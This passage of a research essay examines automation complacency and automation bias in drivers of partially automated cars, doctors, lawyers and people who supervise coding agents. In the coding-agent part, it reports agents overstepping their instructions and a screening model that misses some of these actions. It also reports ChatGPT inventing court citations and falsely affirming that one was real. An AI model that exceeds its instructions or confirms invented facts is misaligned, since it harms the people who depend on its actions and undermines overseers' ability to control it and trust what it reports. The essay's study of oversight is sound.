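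Two crashes are too few to show how common this is, and the official count is unreliable. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025.

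### Weeks and months at the wheel

Testing Bainbridge's prediction about long runs of good performance requires studies that follow drivers over time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, ran one with researchers from MIT. They lent 20 people a car for four weeks and filmed them. Some had a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, and the rest had a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver.

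At first, the Volvo drivers behaved much the same with Pilot Assist as without it. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement with the system on, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off as when they drove manually. The sample was small, and taking a hand off the wheel doesn't necessarily mean missing a hazard. But the researchers compared the same people at the beginning and end of the month, so the increase can't be explained by careless drivers choosing automated cars.

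Researchers at Virginia Tech found a similar pattern in a 2019 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. People who owned cars with lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control were nearly twice as likely to be distracted when both systems were on as when they were off. People who had borrowed such cars for a few weeks were less distracted with the systems on. The owners and borrowers were different people in different cars, so experience may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that a short trial with new users can underestimate how distracted drivers will be once they are used to the systems.

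The best-known evidence on the other side also comes from MIT. Lex Fridman and colleagues (2019) put cameras in 21 Teslas whose owners drove about 323,000 miles, roughly a third of them on Autopilot. They examined nearly 19,000 occasions when the driver took over from Autopilot, including thousands when the system was in some difficulty. The drivers generally noticed in time and responded well, and the researchers concluded that they had maintained a high degree of "functional vigilance".

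This is a serious finding because it comes from real owners on real roads over long periods, and it counts against any claim that partial automation makes every driver stop watching. But drivers in those years had to correct Autopilot every few miles on average. Wiener and Curry expected people to cope well with a machine that fails so often, and the MIT team suggested that Autopilot's visible weaknesses had helped to keep drivers alert. The drivers were also early adopters who knew about the cameras. A fleet of 21 cars is far too small to show how drivers handle a failure that happens once in several hundred thousand miles.

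MIT researchers later analyzed where drivers looked before and after 290 of these handovers. With Autopilot on, drivers looked at the road less and at things unrelated to driving more, and they didn't compensate with longer looks ahead. The NTSB's summary of on-road research, which covers several makes of car, lists longer glances away from the road and more handling of phones and screens under Level 2 automation. The studies are compatible, because drivers can look away more and still handle almost everything as long as the system fails often enough to keep them ready or seldom fails while they are looking away.

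NHTSA's main Autopilot investigation, which ran from 2021 to April 2024, reviewed 956 reported crashes. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Among the crashes it examined more closely, the agency found 59 in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. It linked foreseeable misuse of the system to at least 13 fatal crashes. These findings establish that the problem occurs on public roads, but not how often.

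NHTSA opened further investigations in October 2024 and October 2025 into Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after crashes in poor visibility and reports of cars running red lights. These cases are less clear evidence of complacency, because a car that moves off against a red light may leave even a watchful driver very little time to stop it.

### People who supervise AI agents

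A person who supervises a coding agent has a similar job, though usually without the danger. Under common default settings, the agent asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also reports research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The position paper argues that extended use of these systems wears down the abilities people need to oversee them.

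*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, reports how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Newer users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By that measure, users do check less as they gain experience.

A second measure, how often people interrupted the agent, went the other way. People with about ten sessions interrupted in around 5% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between user messages), while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. Anthropic attributed the rise to experienced users watching the work as it goes and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but part of the rise has a simpler explanation. Once users turn approvals off, they have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad step,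 which they could previously do by refusing it. The experienced users are also the ones who liked the agent enough to keep using it.

We can't infer complacency from either figure without knowing how often the agent failed, and that rate was changing. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Those employees may have sensibly intervened less because the tool had improved.

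Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve about 93% of its permission requests. This figure also doesn't show whether users are complacent, because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve most of them too. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a user who read every request and refused only the dangerous ones would have an approval rate just 0.1 percentage points lower than a user who approved everything unread. To measure attentiveness, a company would have to insert known bad requests into ordinary work and count how many of them its users refused.

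### Do the remedies work?

Bainbridge doubted that people could be forced to pay attention. The classic method in control rooms was to make operators keep a log of the readings, but she remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Early Level 2 cars used a similar method. They checked for slight turning forces on the steering wheel and warned the driver if they detected none.

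IIHS later lent a Tesla with such a system to each of 14 people for a month. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. Over the weeks they got better at responding before the warnings escalated, and they fitted their other activities in between warnings. They had learned to comply with the system without paying steady attention, much as an operator can fill in a log sheet without thinking about the readings.

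Cameras monitor drivers better than steering-wheel sensors do, because a driver can nudge a wheel without looking up. The BlueCruise crashes show that a camera's effectiveness still depends on the rule for judging when a driver is inattentive. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which gives cars safety ratings, wants a car to react when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and to restart the count only after a two-second look at the road. The San Antonio driver had gone well past that limit. The programme also wants cars to detect a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Few American systems were that strict in March 2024, when IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems. It rated 11 poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good.

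But drivers can watch the road and still fail to avoid a crash. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some of them what the system couldn't do. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. Many had apparently expected the car to deal with it, an expectation that attention monitoring can't correct.

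Tesla's December 2023 recall covered about two million cars in the US. A software update made the warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver. Drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive could temporarily lose access to the steering feature. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. It also noted that part of the remedy was opt-in and easy to reverse. The later crashes show that the update didn't eliminate the problem, though it may have reduced it.

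Shared steering gives the driver something to do. In many Level 2 cars, the system switches off when the driver turns the wheel, so drivers learn to leave the wheel alone. A shared system keeps helping while the driver steers within the lane. In an IIHS survey, owners of cars with shared steering were less likely to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel in awkward situations, such as drifting towards the edge of the lane. The idea is promising, but the evidence is thin, because people don't always do what they say in surveys, and Victor's drivers already had their hands on the wheel.

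Bainbridge preferred to use an automatic alarm for monitoring. Automatic emergency braking is one such system in cars, and IIHS has found that it cuts rear-end crashes by about half in ordinary driving. It did nothing in either BlueCruise crash. In Philadelphia, the collision warning was requested only in the last 0.2 seconds. Anthropic has tried a similar approach for coding agents, a mode in which a second model screens each action in place of the user. In Anthropic's own test on real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, the screening model missed 17%. A tired user might well miss more, but Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails applies here too.

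Another way to keep people alert is to add artificial failures, as airport security does when it projects images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest a possible benefit she didn't consider, because people whose automation varied in quality caught far more of its misses. It would be dangerous for carmakers to stage failures at 70 mph, but a company could safely plant a few bad requests among the ones its programmers approve.

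### Scores

| Prediction | Kind of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Operators stop monitoring effectively after a system has long worked well (Bainbridge) | Existence and condition | Borne out for drivers; untestable so far for AI agents |
| Nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour (Bainbridge) | Size | Partly borne out |
| Intermediate reliability may be insidious (Wiener and Curry) | Condition | Partly borne out |
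| Drivers with less to do turn to other activities (Casner, Hutchins and Norman) | Existence | Borne out |
| Making operators record readings doesn't make them notice the readings (Bainbridge) | Remedy | Borne out, in the form of steering-wheel checks |
| An automatic alarm has to do the watching (Bainbridge) | Remedy | Partly borne out |

The first verdict reads Bainbridge's "will not" as a general tendency, since the MIT owners went on dealing with Autopilot's difficulties month after month.

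Wiener and Curry get only partial credit because nobody has compared drivers across a range of reliability levels on real roads. The MIT drivers, whose Autopilot often needed help, and the San Antonio driver, whose car seldom did, differed in the way Wiener and Curry expected, but this compares a study with an accident. The one experiment that held reliability constant at two different levels found no difference between the two levels.

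The half-hour limit is the only numerical prediction here, but it is the least useful for understanding what went wrong on the road. Both drivers had been looking at something else, and both crashed too soon for a mandatory break every half-hour to have helped. The San Antonio driver crashed 26 minutes after starting his car, and the Philadelphia driver 16 minutes after starting hers.

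## Automation bias in people who take advice

Some drivers in Victor's Volvo experiment were looking straight at the obstacle when they hit it, having left the decision to the car. People who take advice from a computer can make a similar mistake even when they have plenty of time and all the relevant information.

Skitka warned in her NASA report that decision aids meant to reduce human error could create new kinds of error, and she noted that medical diagnosis was becoming automated as well as flying. The new errors were omission errors (missing what the aid doesn't flag) and commission errors (following its wrong advice). A mistake counts as either kind only if the person could have done better. A doctor who misses a tumour that nobody could have seen hasn't made an omission error, so a fair test must include people who do the same task without the aid.

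### The "impossible task"

Bainbridge argued that even a conscientious person might have no good way to check a computer's decisions. If a decision can be fully specified, a computer can make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply its criteria more exactly. The person therefore can't check the computer's working as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if a plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the person has no better standard for judging the result.

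The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that checking a decision takes the same skill as making it. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated numbers. The person may also have information the computer lacks, such as that a patient stopped taking a drug last week. Someone who is right less often than the computer overall may still be right when it fails, but this only helps if they can recognise those cases.

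Bainbridge's argument is therefore most convincing when the machine is better than the person at the task, both have the same information, and the person can't quickly check the machine's answer. If she was right about such tasks, a person and a machine together should do no better than the machine alone.

### How a helpful aid causes new errors

Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of every 100 cancers, and a program marks 90 of the 100. When she uses the program, she finds all 90 marked cancers, but she looks less carefully where there is no mark and finds only four of the other ten, instead of the eight she would have found alone. Her total rises from 80 to 94, but she misses four cancers that she would have caught without the program.

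If the program marked only 60 of the 100 cancers and she behaved the same way, she would find those 60 and 16 of the other 40. Her total of 76 would be lower than if she worked alone. With these numbers, the program has to mark about 67 cancers to improve her total.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both effects in the laboratory. They had 80 students keep a target centred with a joystick while responding to events on a map and a set of gauges. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right.

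Skitka's report gives the average number of events that each group handled correctly (the 6.0 in the third row follows by subtraction).

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. The aided students still did better overall, because they gained 11 events when the aid was right and lost six when it was wrong. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but this is true only of the unannounced events, not of the total.

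Professional pilots made the same kind of error in a simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, yet afterwards they wrote that such a message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots used to computerised cockpits were likely to "remember" expected cues that hadn't been there. People who misremember in this way can't reliably report how much they defer to automation, so surveys of doctors or programmers may understate the problem.

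### The medical evidence before 2017

Computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, was an early large-scale test. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes an experiment in which mammogram readers failed to act on cancers that the software hadn't marked. When an image was ambiguous, they took the lack of a mark as reassurance that the woman didn't need further tests.

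American clinics adopted the software widely and insurers paid for it, but Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. In one of them, Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared mammograms that US radiologists had read with and without the software. The radiologists found about 85% of cancers with it and 87% without it, not a significant difference. But among the 107 radiologists who had read both with and without it, sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was significantly lower with the software. This second comparison comes from ordinary practice and covers the same radiologists with and without the software, though they read different mammograms each way.

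Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed the wider literature on automation bias, mostly in health care. They pooled the few comparable experiments and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. The effect in individual studies could be small. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians switched from a correct decision to the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases.

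The best early evidence of harm to patients concerns electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Many ECG machines print a suggested diagnosis with the trace. In a study described in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, they gave patients unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm and prevent clots, which can cause dangerous bleeding or new rhythm problems. These were commission errors, because the clinicians followed wrong advice when they could have read the trace themselves.

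### Experts given wrong suggestions

Researchers have since repeated these tests with newer image-reading programs, or with advice they made up and attributed to AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the ratings right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

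These figures are a poor measure of how far AI misleads radiologists, though they are often quoted as one. The experiment had no unaided group, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms by themselves. Part of the gap also reflects the help they got from correct suggestions. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the system was simulated, so its numbers can't be applied directly to a deployed tool. A program that was wrong 30% of the time might also lose its users' trust within weeks.

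Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a commercial program and included the missing comparison with unaided reading. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases twice, six weeks apart, first alone and then with the program. On the cancers that the program missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye trackers recorded fewer fixations per second on these cases, 0.44 compared with 0.47, but the change is small, so the readers probably also interpreted what they saw differently.

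But the readers didn't follow the program blindly. Among normal cases that it wrongly flagged, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% without the program to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* includes one such case, in which the program gave three areas suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on this mammogram without the program, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. Both changes could also have occurred simply because the readers called back fewer women in the second round. Every reader used the program second, so the study can't fully separate this from the program's effect.

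The test set was also unusual, with 14 missed cancers among 60 cases. Only a few women in every thousand have a cancer at a screening visit, and the program would find most of those. The experiment shows what happens when the program misses a cancer, but the number that radiologists overlook as a result in practice depends on how often the program misses one. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which the researchers called a more efficient search. The same habit could explain both results, since concentrating on marked areas saves effort when the marks are right but can lead radiologists to miss cancers when the marks are wrong.

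Other experiments also found automation bias, but the size of the effect varied. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall but also led them to overturn correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

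Experience reduces automation bias, but not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but did not change the share for very experienced readers. That study had only nine readers. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion they received was wrong.

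It is also unclear how much of this bias is specific to machines. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites an experiment in which physicians who received wrong advice about chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those who received correct advice. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to an AI or to a colleague. People may trust advice too much in general, in which case replacing the program with a second doctor might not solve the problem.

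### Doctors, lawyers and programmers with language models

Unlike a mark on a mammogram, an LLM's advice can include a fluent argument for a wrong answer. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by such arguments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

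The physicians offered flawed advice scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if those cases accounted for the whole gap, the difference on them would have been about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

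This is good evidence that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, even when they have been taught to question it. It doesn't show that the training failed, because there was no untrained group. It also doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none, because every participant was offered advice. In a study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI support increased the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, and incorrect support reduced accuracy below the baseline.

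*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of LLM advice have used written cases. There is much less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted the chatbot's content. They could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This counts against wholesale copying, but a comparison of averages could easily miss an occasional doctor who accepted a serious mistake.

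Lawyers have provided the clearest examples outside the laboratory. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, one of the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting brief cited several court decisions that didn't exist. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, it answered that it was. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The case received worldwide publicity, but lawyers continued to make the same mistake. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions involving invented material, many of them involving people who represented themselves.

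Citing a case that an LLM invented is a clear commission error, because anyone with access to a legal database can check in minutes whether the case exists. Judges have recorded these errors in public rulings, so researchers don't have to infer them from simulations. But the rulings don't show how often lawyers make this mistake, because there is no count of LLM-assisted briefs whose citations someone checked. The rulings also include only errors that an opponent or a judge noticed, and a real case cited for a point it doesn't support is harder to catch than an invented one.

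Programmers face a milder version of the problem. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes programmers who coped with many suggestions by scanning them for expected keywords or structures. One said that errors were hard to spot because people don't understand code as well when they haven't written it. These programmers used early coding assistants, which made many more mistakes than current ones. But scanning is a poor way to find the mistakes that remain, since faulty code can also contain the expected keywords.

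### People and machines together

In some trials, doctors would have done better to defer more. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians up to six written cases and an hour to diagnose them. Half could use an LLM along with their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with the LLM had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, not a significant difference. The LLM working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the LLM had access to better answers but mostly failed to benefit, which is closer to disuse than to automation bias.

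Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. This is close to what Bainbridge's argument implies. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

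An average can hide cases in which a person's check was valuable. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children with osteogenesis imperfecta*, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them. Those figures leave out the times when they wrongly agreed with it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers who were given a wrong first opinion had about twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision when that opinion came from an AI as when it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a person), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

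These comparisons support an objection to the idea of automation bias, which is that deferring to a system is rational when it is usually right. If the system is right 95% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and the person can't tell when the system is wrong, always following the system gives the best results. An observer who looks only at the 5% of cases where the system is wrong will call the person biased.

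The results from Skitka's students support this objection only in part. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who obeyed it without looking at anything else would have scored 88. The students who had the aid averaged 88.7, so they gained almost nothing from their gauges, but they still beat the unaided students. However, they knew that the gauges were always right, and they greatly underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it actually caught 94%. Anyone who really expected it to fail that often should have checked. Students who thought that it gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors, which is consistent with the objection, though perhaps they thought so because they had checked and caught its mistakes.

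Whether to check depends on how much work the check takes and how much harm an error could do. Suppose 99% of an LLM's citations are real and a brief contains 20 of them. If the errors are independent, there is about an 18% chance that at least one is invented. Looking up the citations in a database would take a few minutes and remove a risk of public sanctions, so the objection doesn't excuse the lawyers. It is a better excuse for a radiologist, who has no equivalent database and would have to read every scan as if the program didn't exist.

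There may also be legal reasons to defer. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who believes this may follow advice they doubt, and an experiment in which participants face no legal risk would not detect this effect.

### Explanations, confidence scores and deciding first

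Bainbridge thought that if people had to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they could follow, even if this was less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagreed couldn't trace where the disagreement began. Developers now usually take the easier approach of adding an explanation to a decision the system has reached by other means. An image program may highlight the area that most influenced its decision, and an LLM can write out its reasons. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that such reasons can help physicians understand and verify a diagnosis.

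*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. An explanation helps when it contains something the reader can check, such as a test result or a citation. Otherwise, it mainly makes the answer more persuasive, whether or not the answer is right. Pesapane, a breast radiologist, warns that a highlighted area shows which part of an image the program relied on but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

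People can use a confidence score to decide when to check an AI's answer, provided that the score is low when the AI is wrong. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a program that estimates how reliable an AI's reading of a mammogram is. Its sensitivity was 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. Well over 99% of women at a screening visit don't have cancer, so the sample must have contained a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. These figures measure accuracy, but to show that the scores reduce automation bias, researchers would have to find that readers who see them reject more wrong suggestions without also rejecting more correct ones.

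Pesapane advises trainees to read the scan before opening the AI's output. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

People who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still change their minds for the worse. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's readings of radiographs before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. Deciding first may still be worthwhile, because it leaves a record of what the person thought before the AI could influence them.

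Skitka tested simpler remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Adding a second crew member didn't reduce either kind of error, nor did telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions or displaying "Verify" beside each one. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced wrong compliance from 3.8 errors out of six to 2.6, but had no effect on missed events. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which also reviewed later attempts, concluded that countermeasures, including training about automation bias, had had little success. It also noted that more accurate aids increase the rate of automation bias, so improving an aid reduces errors but leaves people less able to catch those that remain.

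Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel that way.

### Scores

| Prediction | Kind of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People will follow wrong advice when better information is available (Skitka) | Existence | Borne out |
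| People will miss problems that the aid doesn't flag (Skitka) | Existence | Partly borne out |
| Expertise doesn't prevent these errors (Mosier and colleagues) | Condition | Partly borne out |
| Someone who checks a machine that decides better has an impossible task (Bainbridge) | Condition | Partly borne out |
| People can monitor a computer's decisions in detail only if it decides by methods they can follow (Bainbridge) | Remedy | Untestable so far |
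| Teaching people about the two errors reduces wrong compliance (Skitka) | Remedy | Partly borne out |

The prediction that people would follow wrong advice is better supported because such errors have been recorded in real hospitals and courts. Omission errors rarely leave a record, since a missed cancer looks the same on file whether or not the reader would have found it without the software. The experiments on omission are consistent, but the main evidence from ordinary practice is Lehman's comparison, which concerns older software.

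The claim about teaching deserves only partial credit because its evidence comes from students doing a simulated task, and the results in the later review of countermeasures were discouraging.

Current image programs and LLMs don't work in a way that would test Bainbridge's claim about methods. Explanations added after a decision don't meet her condition, and an LLM's written reasons may not describe how it reached its answer. The poor record of such explanations therefore doesn't refute her.

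Bainbridge's word "impossible" was too strong, as the radiologists who overruled the fracture program showed. She was closer to right about tasks that the machine clearly does better than people. On those tasks, people have usually failed to improve on the machine's answers, partly because they sometimes reject its advice when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

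## Alerts that clinicians ignore

The physicians who gained almost nothing from an LLM that diagnosed better than they did are an example of disuse. Hospitals are a good place to study disuse because their software records each warning and each dismissal.

Wiener and Curry treated one cause of disuse as already well known. People ignore an alarm once they have learned that it may be false, and pilots were already doing so with some cockpit alarms. Wiener and Curry also worried about the number of alarms. Designers tended to add a warning device after each serious accident, and many people in aviation thought that pilots could no longer take in all the warnings. The number of warnings and caution alerts rose from 172 on the DC-8 to 418 on the larger DC-10 that followed, and from 188 on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the larger 747. A single fault could set off many of them, some superfluous or misleading.

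### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Parasuraman and Riley blamed disuse largely on false alarms, which they attributed largely to designers who overlooked the base rate, meaning how common the danger is. An alarm set to miss very little will also go off for many harmless events, and if the danger is rare, these false alarms will far outnumber the real ones.

Suppose that 1 in 100 patients has a condition. An alert has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of patients who have the condition) and 90% specificity (it stays silent for 90% of those who don't). Among 10,000 patients, 100 have the condition and the alert flags 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 9,900, which is 990 people. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are true, or about 8%. In general:

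share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Half the alerts would be true if the condition affected 1 patient in 10, but fewer than 1% would be if it affected 1 in 1,000. In the original example, raising the specificity to 99% increases the share of true alerts to 48%. A designer can therefore improve the share, but only by using a very specific detector or accepting more missed cases.

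Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same point about cars, where even a sensitive warning system would mostly go off when no crash was coming. As a result, operators often respond to such warnings slowly or not at all, as Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) described. The arithmetic behind the false alarms can't turn out to be wrong, but later evidence can test whether designers installed such alarms and whether people ignored them.

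### Drug warnings

The largest record of ignored alerts comes from software that checks prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. An override rate alone can't show whether the clinicians were wrong, though people often quote such figures as proof of alert fatigue. A doctor may dismiss an allergy warning because the patient has taken the drug safely for years, which is information that the program lacks or doesn't use.

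In the studies, pharmacists or doctors therefore judged a sample of the overrides against guidelines and patients' charts. In one study in the review, clinicians overrode 82% of drug-allergy alerts, and the judges thought 96.5% of those overrides appropriate. In another, clinicians overrode 78% of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function, and the judges thought only 29% of those overrides appropriate. Although the override rates were similar, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 3% of all allergy alerts and about 55% of all kidney alerts.

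These judgements are less reliable than they look. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but each study used its own criteria, and the share of drug-interaction overrides that reviewers called appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. Clinicians' most common reasons for overriding an alert included "will monitor", which justifies the override only if someone then monitors the patient.

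*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care, from the 62 clinicians who overrode the most. About a third of the overrides were inappropriate, and the drug combinations put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage, or serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction. Only five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for actual harm, and all five reported more of it after inappropriate overrides.

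Software at a large teaching hospital issued 38,409 alerts for "very severe" drug interactions between 2019 and 2021, and prescribers overrode 88% of them, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in 3.2% of cases. If that rate held for every override, about 1,100 of the 33,900 needed correcting. Prescribers were right to ignore nearly all of these alerts, but the few they should have heeded could have mattered a great deal. A single pairing of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for half of all the alerts, so the hospital could have removed much of the burden by fixing one rule.

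### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had published a thorough test of it.

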